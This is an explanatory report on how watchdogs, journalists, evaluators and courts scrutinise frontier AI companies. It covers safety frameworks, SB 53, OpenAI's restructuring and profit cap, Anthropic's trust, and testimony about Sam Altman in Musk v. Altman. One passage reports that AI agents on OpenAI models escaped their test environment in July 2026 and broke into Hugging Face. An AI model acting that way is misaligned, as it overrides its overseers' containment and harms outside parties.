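# Independent watchdog scrutiny of frontier AI companies: governance, safety processes and leadership

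## Who watches AI companies from outside, and what they check

Independent nonprofits, researchers, journalists and former employees scrutinize the conduct of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies have published rules for testing their own models and signed promises to governments, and some have set up unusual boards meant to keep profit from overriding safety. The watchdogs try to find out whether the companies keep these commitments. Much of this work developed in place of regulation. California's SB 53, the first American state law that requires the largest developers to publish safety rules and follow them, took effect only in January 2026.

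### The outsiders

Here, a watchdog is an outside body that checks a company's conduct and publishes its findings, without legal power over the company. The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded in early 2024 that relies heavily on volunteers, is an advocacy watchdog. It compares companies' behaviour with their stated policies and campaigns publicly when it finds a gap. Its founder borrowed the method from animal welfare groups, which won cage-free egg pledges from American food companies by threatening to expose them one at a time. The Midas Project's first target was Cognition, a start-up selling an autonomous coding agent. The campaigners could find no published safety policy from Cognition, and the company did not return their emails. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, an American group that campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, jointly published The OpenAI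 Files, a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance and leadership.

Scorers grade companies against a fixed list of criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the main companies. Evaluators test models or review safety work with the company's permission. The best-known evaluator is METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

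Journalists work without the companies' permission and usually don't need it, because their material comes from people willing to talk. Unlike all of these groups, regulators can compel answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

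### What each of them can see

That lawsuit concerns an incident that many of these outsiders examined. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention.

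Most advocacy watchdogs work from public documents. In this case they had Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, OpenAI's disclosure five days later and a longer technical report in August. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and policy advocates, compared such material with twenty commitments OpenAI had made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The coalition marked five of the twenty as met and three as potentially broken. It could label another eight only "presumed compliant", mostly because it found no public evidence either way. Watchdogs that rely on public documents can notice when a company contradicts itself, but they can check little about matters on which it has published nothing.

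Leaks and interviews provide some of the missing information. Reuters reported on 24 July, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had taken about a week to notice what its agents were doing. The weakness of all such reporting is that readers have to trust the journalist's judgement of sources whose names and motives they don't know.

Sworn testimony is more reliable, because a witness who lies risks prosecution. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's suit against the company. He said the committee had twice formally asked that a model's release be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other releases. But a witness answers lawyers' questions, which follow the dispute between the parties. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the public still does not know when the committee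 used its power, or why.

Some outsiders have access because a company invited them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its technical report. An embedded evaluator has more access, working inside a company with access close to an employee's. According to the commentator Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of its stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic intends to accept such evaluators. Invited outsiders can see evidence that is unlikely to leak in full, but their access depends on the company, which can set the terms.

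A subpoena removes that dependence in principle. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the watchdog site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). But a subpoena can take time to produce answers. The Los Angeles Times reported that when Bonta sued, two months after his subpoena, his office complained that OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about other incidents.

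### The promises

AI companies wrote most of the standards that watchdogs check them against. The central one is the safety framework, in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September.

In the usual process, the company picks a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests its models against the threshold, typically before release and at intervals during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and limit what users can get out of it. If the safeguards fall short, the company must stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds.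 OpenAI may not release a model rated "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model rated "Critical" needs those safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Frameworks vary a good deal in what they commit a company to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve that existed at the time. All twelve cover safeguards on release and mention some form of oversight. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit the company to tests that try to draw out everything a model can do. This is a serious omission in the other five, because a weak test can pass a dangerous model. All twelve also provide for their own revision, so a watchdog has to keep old versions to notice when a company has weakened a commitment.

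The framework's companion document is the system card, which some companies call a model card. It is published with a model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company writes both documents, and a watchdog can use them to compare the tests the company was supposed to run with the tests it says it ran.

Voluntary commitments are public promises, often made to governments, that no law enforces. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect the weights and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The wording was loose, and the companies set no common test for compliance. The pledge that sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check because they promised to publish safety frameworks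 by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve that had published one. The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker follows each signatory's progress.

In 2026, six technology executives signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement. They promised to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

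SB 53 made part of this law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within fifteen days, or within a day if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

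The statute leaves the content of the framework largely to the company, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain believes OpenAI has done this. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and European rules. Its older Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally and provides for outside testing. The new one deals largely with external releases, and under it OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaching the newer, narrower document, not the older one. Critics have already alleged one violation of the law, over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

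### How OpenAI and Anthropic are governed

Both companies also made promises about who would be in charge. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group, can replace them at any time, and held 26% of its shares when the restructuring closed. California Attorney General Bonta investigated the plan for a year and a half and announced concessions on safety and charitable assets in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The concessions require the Group's directors to consider only the mission,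 not investors' returns, when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards and halt a release. The overlap between the two boards raises doubts about this arrangement. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and government adviser whom the Foundation appointed to its board and safety committee in September 2026. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff for overseeing the company.

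Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit above it, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees, who hold a special class of stock with no claim on profits and use it to elect a majority of the board. The Trust elects four of the seven directors and a general shareholder vote elects the other three, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of that general vote through a joint company, so they can fill the three seats on their own. Sitting trustees choose new trustees. Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October 2026, one of them by the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; the fifth fell vacant when a trustee left to become an Anthropic executive, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds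 Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). The board has a safety and risk committee of two directors, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported from the filing. How much the Trust could do against the founders' wishes is open to doubt. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it, and expects it to act more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

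Watchdogs work from different documents for the two companies. OpenAI made its concessions in agreements with two attorneys general, who can act if the company breaks them. Anthropic's arrangements are set out in its charter and its securities filings, and a material misstatement in those filings can bring legal liability.

### What would count as accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on European Union institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". The forum can be a court, a parliament or a journalist. People who write about AI companies use the word more broadly, for almost anything from publishing a report to losing a lawsuit.

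On this definition, a system card provides transparency rather than accountability, because a document addressed to everybody need not face scrutiny from anybody in particular. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability. Some scholars would call an actor accountable once it has reported, justified itself and debated the matter, but Bovens holds that sanctions or other consequences must also be possible, even if none follow. A company that answers its critics at length therefore meets the looser standard, but it meets his only if a bad answer could have consequences for the company.

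For Bovens, consequences can include reputational damage as well as fines, and someone other than the forum can impose them. In his example, an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Watchdogs similarly rely on attorneys general, legislators, investors and employees to apply pressure. But they usually lack the first element, an obligation on the company to answer them. Cognition, for example, could ignore the Midas Project's emails because it didn't owe the group a reply.

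Bovens's stages suggest three questions about any watchdog evidence: whether it reveals information, whether someone judges that information, and whether a consequence follows or could follow. Kolter's testimony revealed the two requests for delay, and Not For Private Gain judged them to be evidence that OpenAI had honoured the committee's power to halt releases. Nobody outside the company could tell whether two was the right number.

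## Collections of public documents: The OpenAI Files

*The OpenAI Files* is an interactive website of more than 50 pages, published by the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project on 18 June 2025. It draws on old announcements, court papers and news articles, which contain much of what outsiders know about OpenAI but which few people have read together. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, spent about a year collecting the material and about a month turning it into a report.

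### Contents and proposals

The two groups drew on more than 200 sources, according to their press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The sources include company announcements, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and a lot of press coverage. Johnston and his colleagues sorted the material into four areas. "Restructuring" covers OpenAI's plan to change its legal form, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware were then examining and could have blocked. "CEO integrity" concerns Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board fired as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated within days. The other two areas are "transparency and safety" and "conflicts of interest", mainly those of board members.

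The site often puts an old OpenAI statement, labelled "Then", beside a recent one, labelled "Now". In The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025), Johnston called the site an "archival project" and said readers should draw their own conclusions.

The OpenAI Files also proposes reforms in governance, leadership and the sharing of benefits, including closer vetting of leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest. Under the more concrete recommendations in the press release, OpenAI would keep its limits on investors' profits, keep its mission ahead of its other duties, and accept oversight strong enough to hold it to its past commitments. Most of these recommendations are for OpenAI to keep promises it had already made.

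### The profit cap

The restructuring charge illustrates the method well because OpenAI published much of the evidence itself. In March 2019, the company set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power. Under the terms in its announcement, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that.

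The cap mattered because OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If it succeeded, OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff, and the nonprofit would use the rest for the public. Some people doubted from the start that so high a limit would restrain anyone, and TechCrunch reported in March 2019 that they considered the structure "limited" in name only.

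*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, corrects the common assumption that OpenAI capped every investor's return at 100 times their investment, a mistake its writer had also made. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later ones to get lower multiples. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investors. The largest investments therefore had caps well below 100 times.

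In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* attributed the increase to "a rule change" and named no source. According to the forum post, OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged the change. When Johnston published in June 2025, anyone tracing the cap still had to rely largely on journalists' reports for this change.

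Evidence from *Musk v. Altman* later supported them. In May 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered questions about a January 2023 memo to the company's board. GeekWire reported that the memo projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's "single digits". A footnote showed a 20% annual increase in the limit starting in 2025. After ten years the limit would be about six times as high, so Microsoft could have collected roughly $570 billion if it had received nothing in the meantime.

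Each increase hurt the nonprofit, which could collect the excess only after investors had reached their limits. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law who testified for Musk, said OpenAI would have had to earn $275 billion to pay everyone up to their limits under the 2023 agreement. The nonprofit's share of that sum was about 2.2% (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella replied that Microsoft had risked ending up with nothing. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU, 2026, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*).

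The plan to remove the cap first surfaced in August 2024, when the Financial Times, citing insiders, reported that OpenAI was discussing it, according to CryptoSlate. That December, in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan for a public benefit corporation with "ordinary shares of stock", but did not explicitly say it would remove the cap. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, on 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it would replace its "complex capped-profit structure" with one in which "everyone has stock". Not For Private Gain, the coalition that later checked OpenAI's twenty commitments, kept a table of safeguards under each version of the plan. It marked the cap "Rumored no" for the December plan and "No" after the May announcement.

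When *The OpenAI Files* charged that OpenAI planned to lift the cap, the company had already announced the plan. The summary on the site's home page goes straight from the cap of 100 times to its removal, omitting the lower limits that OpenAI negotiated with later investors and the reported increases. Someone who read only the summary would think the cap hadn't changed until 2025.

### Control in name only

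In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the new corporation would run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable projects in areas such as health and education. After talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. But Johnston and his co-authors charged that the nonprofit's board would lack some of the authority it needed to hold the company to its mission.

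Their argument concerns directors' legal duties. The journalist Garrison Lovely had made it in more detail a month earlier in his newsletter, Obsolete. Under the old structure, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm put the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to weigh the two against each other. The nonprofit could replace directors it disliked, but that power would not change their legal duties. Lovely added that legal scholars could not find a case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission.

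OpenAI had more or less conceded the premise in December, when it complained that the existing structure "does not allow the Board to directly consider the interests" of those financing the mission. The dispute was over how effective the nonprofit's remaining powers would be. Lovely obtained a letter to California's attorney general, dated 15 May 2025, in which OpenAI's lawyers said the nonprofit would be able to dismiss the corporation's directors. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain welcomed this but called it "a far cry" from direct control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor that could reclaim $10 billion if the restructuring fell through, seemed untroubled by the new plan. Its finance chief said "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective.

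Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, read the May plan differently. In Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), he said it would essentially maintain the status quo, which he complained had already failed to protect the mission. The events of November 2023 give that view some support. The nonprofit board had full legal control when it fired Altman, but it gave way within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. *The OpenAI Files* compares legal powers before and after the restructuring, so it can overstate how much practical control the nonprofit had to lose.

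The charge was also a prediction about a plan that was not yet final. The attorneys general later secured concessions that partly addressed it, mainly on safety decisions, but OpenAI still removed the profit cap.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's main argument was that it needed to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By May 2025 Altman was writing of hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, and perhaps eventually trillions. OpenAI said that investors willing to provide such sums needed "conventional equity" and a less unusual structure. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of how the company was governed. Lovely noted that this was hard to reconcile with an earlier Bloomberg report that demand for shares in one of those rounds had exceeded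 supply.

Altman also argued that the cap made sense when a single company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Yet if competition kept profits ordinary, the cap would rarely take effect, and investors would have little reason to object to it. Their wish to remove it suggests that they still saw a chance of extraordinary profits. However, a cap that differs from investor to investor is also inconvenient. Altman told Fortune (2025) that the new form would be easier to understand, and that better access to capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier.

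OpenAI's last argument was that the nonprofit would also gain, because it would become a large shareholder. Whether it does depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received about 2% of the first $275 billion and everything after that. In the restructuring it got 26% of the shares, which give it part of any payout. On these figures, the nonprofit does better with the shares unless OpenAI pays out more than about $360 billion in total. If the yearly increases had doubled investors' limits first, that break-even point would be around $730 billion. These calculations leave out investors who joined after 2023 and a right to further shares that the nonprofit also received.

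Nobody could have done this calculation properly from public documents in June 2025. Even after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain complained in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI had never disclosed the details of the caps. Outsiders could still estimate the total closely. The columnist Matt Levine put the old limits at about $272 billion in total, a figure Mowshowitz cited in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Schizer testified to a sum $3 billion higher.

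### How well the sources support the claims

The restructuring charge is unusually well documented, but much of the rest of the report relies on weaker material. The site's home page displays remarks by three former executives side by side. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, wrote on X when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The other two remarks, by the former chief technology officer Mira Murati and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, question whether Altman should lead the company to AGI. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that both come from one article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic. If Hao's sources were mistaken, neither remark would be reliable.

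Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, had already accused him of "outright lying to the board" in a podcast interview covered by Fortune (2024). The OpenAI Files also quotes a Vox reporter who had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, and a Washington Post article about complaints from senior employees. The Verge noted that the site's charts of OpenAI's corporate structure and Altman's investments are its authors' "best guess".

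| Claim | Main source in June 2025 | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI planned to end the profit cap | Company document: OpenAI | Strong, since OpenAI announced it |
| Investors pressed for the restructuring | Company document: OpenAI; lawyers' letter obtained by Obsolete | Strong, though "appease" is the authors' word |
| The nonprofit would lack the authority it needed | Authors' inference from company documents and Delaware law | Strong on the directors' duties, speculative on the effect |
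| Safety came second to products | Named witness: Leike | Strong as evidence of one senior insider's view |
| Altman lied to directors | Named witness: Toner, in Fortune | First-hand, from one side of the dispute |
| Staff who left could lose shares they had earned | Press report: Vox, whose reporter had seen the agreement | Fairly strong, because a document lay behind it |
| Murati and Sutskever doubted Altman | Press report: one Atlantic article | Depends on Hao's reporting |
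| Senior employees called Altman psychologically abusive | Unnamed employees, in The Washington Post | Hard for readers to judge |
| Altman's investments overlapped with OpenAI's business | Authors' inference from public information | Shows a possible conflict, not misuse |

The report also draws on legal complaints, although the home page cites none. A complaint contains one party's allegations, so it carries less weight than a document or testimony that the other side has had a chance to challenge.

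An anonymous source can be right. The 20% increase rested on press reports for more than two years before the Microsoft memo supported it. But a reader in 2025 could not tell which of the unconfirmed claims later evidence would support.

### What a compilation adds and leaves out

As The Verge observed, news outlets had already covered most of these matters, one story at a time. Collecting them makes gradual changes visible. OpenAI's May 2025 announcement mentions the capped-profit structure only to explain why it no longer makes sense. Readers need the 2019 announcement to learn that OpenAI once called the cap "an important first step" towards making sure that most of the value it created would benefit everyone.

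The report adds few new facts, however. Nolan found that much of its information had already appeared in the press. Its two hundred sources are also not all independent, because articles repeat one another and often draw on the same few people.

The selection is one-sided, as one of the "Then" quotations shows. In it, OpenAI promises to put its mission ahead of investors' returns and says it is committed to that mission "regardless of how the world evolves". An ellipsis between the two statements omits OpenAI's warning that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". A reader of the shortened version would not know that OpenAI had said from the beginning that it might alter the structure. The "Now" quotation beside it comes from the December 2024 plan, which OpenAI had partly withdrawn six weeks before the report came out, but the quoted passage, on ordinary shares and the balancing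 of interests, still applied to the revised plan.

The tone doesn't always suit an archive either. The OpenAI Files calls the restructuring "the final unmasking" of a company that can't sustain its founding myth. In the press release, Johnston says OpenAI's nonprofit structure creates "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". In practice, an ordinary reader could not enforce a charity's duties, which is the job of the attorneys general.

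Former employees supplied much of the testimony, and people who left unhappy are more likely to speak. In November 2023, the vast majority of OpenAI's roughly 700 staff signed a letter demanding changes to the board that had fired Altman. The letter counts in Altman's favor, but it may overstate staff support for him. One signatory told Lovely that employees had millions of dollars at stake in a pending share sale, and that many signed because they feared the company would collapse, even though they didn't trust Altman.

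Because the report covers only OpenAI, it can't show whether OpenAI behaves worse than its competitors. Altman pointed out that Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations. OpenAI was therefore adopting its rivals' legal form, and it attracted more criticism partly because it had promised more. Weissman said that OpenAI had put safety second "far more so" than Microsoft or Google. Testing that claim would take a similar year of collecting documents on each of the other companies.

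### OpenAI's response

OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Nolan. It had already defended the restructuring in its announcements and in the letter to California's attorney general, where its lawyers said that many of OpenAI's most powerful detractors, including Musk, stood to profit if the company faltered. Johnston and his co-authors seem to have expected the same accusation, and stated on the site that they had received no funding, editorial direction or other support from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI.

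An archived copy of the home page gives 18 June 2025 as the date of both publication and last update, and lists no corrections. The lack of corrections is weak evidence of the report's accuracy, since OpenAI was best placed to point out mistakes and had chosen not to comment. Two months after publication, a man came to Johnston's door with a subpoena from OpenAI, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

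## Court records and press investigations about company leaders

Sam Altman's honesty and finances have drawn more scrutiny than any other AI executive's, and much of it goes back to 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him. *The OpenAI Files* relied mostly on what the people involved had published or told reporters. In 2026, several of them had to answer questions under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, and journalists traced Altman's private investments in new detail.

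### The dismissal and the WilmerHale review

Four directors dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors offered no example. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

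On 21 November, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him and D'Angelo on the new board. Taylor and Summers then oversaw a review of the dismissal. In a December update (OpenAI, 2023), Taylor said they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. Both men owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so they were not ideally placed to commission an inquiry into him.

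WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. They found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. They concluded that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again.

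OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and the summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled the old board. WilmerHale did conclude that the November announcement accurately described the board's reasons, meaning that the directors acted because they thought Altman wasn't candid with them. The phrase "did not mandate removal" does not clear him, because a board can dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't oblige it to. It could apply to a chief executive who did nothing wrong or to one whom many boards would have dismissed.

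Alongside the summary, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees. It didn't explain what had been wrong with the old conflict-of-interest policy.

### Testimony about Altman's honesty

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriched themselves. Altman's honesty mattered to the case because Musk said Altman's reassurances had led him to delay suing. When the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, Musk's lawyers spent considerable time on Altman's 2023 dismissal.

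Sutskever, who gave the most sweeping testimony, said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. At the board's request, he put the evidence into a 52-page document. He confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another, and said such conduct did not help with any grand goal, including safe artificial general intelligence.

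In a video deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip pre-release review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). An accusation this specific is more useful than a general complaint about character, because OpenAI's lawyers would know what they had cleared. It also seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not behind the dismissal. The accusation and the finding could both be true if the directors hadn't heard about the incident, or if they minded the false statement more than the skipped review.

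Former directors Toner and McCauley testified that they had removed Altman for a pattern of behaviour involving his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The 2023 announcement did not mention resistance to oversight. Its inclusion in the testimony suggests that the directors were worried about whether they could supervise Altman, as well as about particular falsehoods.

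These witnesses did not form their views independently. Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever had also discussed Altman's behaviour with Murati "for a long time". Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be. Murati's account of the safety board is stronger in this respect because she was describing something Altman had said to her.

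Witnesses Sutskever and Murati now run their own AI companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which could benefit if OpenAI's reputation suffered. But Sutskever also testified that he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a great deal if his testimony damaged the company. In 2023 he regretted Altman's dismissal and voted to reinstate him because he feared OpenAI would collapse, but at the trial he did not withdraw his account of Altman's conduct.

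The same evidence had reached the press a month before he testified. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker based partly on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei. The journalists described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). The article and the testimony only partly corroborate each other because Sutskever was a source for both. Amodei's memos add another insider's view, but he left to co-found Anthropic and now leads it as OpenAI's closest rival.

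### Altman's answers

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination on 12 May by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so. Asked about business associates who had called him deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say that. Molo then asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, and Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo objected that this did not answer the question, Altman said, "I do not think so", according to DW.

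Altman was more definite about his dismissal. He said he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Like WilmerHale, he criticised how the directors had removed him. His defence concerns intent, so it could be true even if some of what he told the directors was wrong. However, a misunderstanding would not easily explain Murati's story unless Altman had himself misunderstood the lawyers.

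The Mendocino Voice reported that Molo read out the names of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. DW reported that he cited seven former OpenAI officials who called Altman untrustworthy. Molo's job was to discredit Altman as a witness, so he had no reason to count colleagues who trusted him. One such colleague, Taylor, had testified the day before that Altman was "forthright" about his involvement in other companies. Taylor's evidence mainly concerns the period after he became chairman, so he and the former directors could both be right about how Altman dealt with them.

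### What the lawsuit uncovered

*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the parties put hundreds of pages of private records into evidence, including emails, text messages, meeting notes and Brockman's personal diaries. Records like these have an advantage over testimony because people wrote them before they knew what would matter in court. In one exchange from the days when Altman was out of his job, he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

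The court also obtained information about money and negotiations that neither OpenAI nor its executives had volunteered. Brockman disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion. Sutskever confirmed that, after dismissing Altman, the remaining directors had met Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI's public statements at the time gave no hint of this meeting. The meeting is relevant to the board's motives, but it doesn't show that the directors had planned a merger when they dismissed Altman.

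Even when a court compels evidence, the lawyers choose what to look for and what to show the jury. Musk's lawyers looked for material on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity, and had little reason to look into how carefully OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI's lawyers sought evidence that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor, and also subpoenaed nonprofits. WilmerHale had read more than 30,000 documents, while the jury saw hundreds of pages picked by the two sides. Those pages were unlikely to include documents that embarrassed both sides or helped neither.

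### How the case ended

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had asked the court to award more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the restructuring.

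California allows three years to bring a claim for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the case depended on when Musk learned of the conduct he was suing over. He said he had believed Altman's reassurances until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion in the for-profit arm. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had known of plans for a for-profit company since at least 2017 and had pushed for one himself. The jury found that he knew about the conduct by 2021.

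That finding undermines Musk's account of why he waited. It doesn't show whether Altman's reassurances were honest, since Musk could have received false assurances and still have known enough to sue. The jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duties to the nonprofit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That decision would have concerned the charity's purpose and assets, not whether Altman lied to the board in 2023. Lawyers raised Altman's dismissal that year largely to test how far the jury could believe him.

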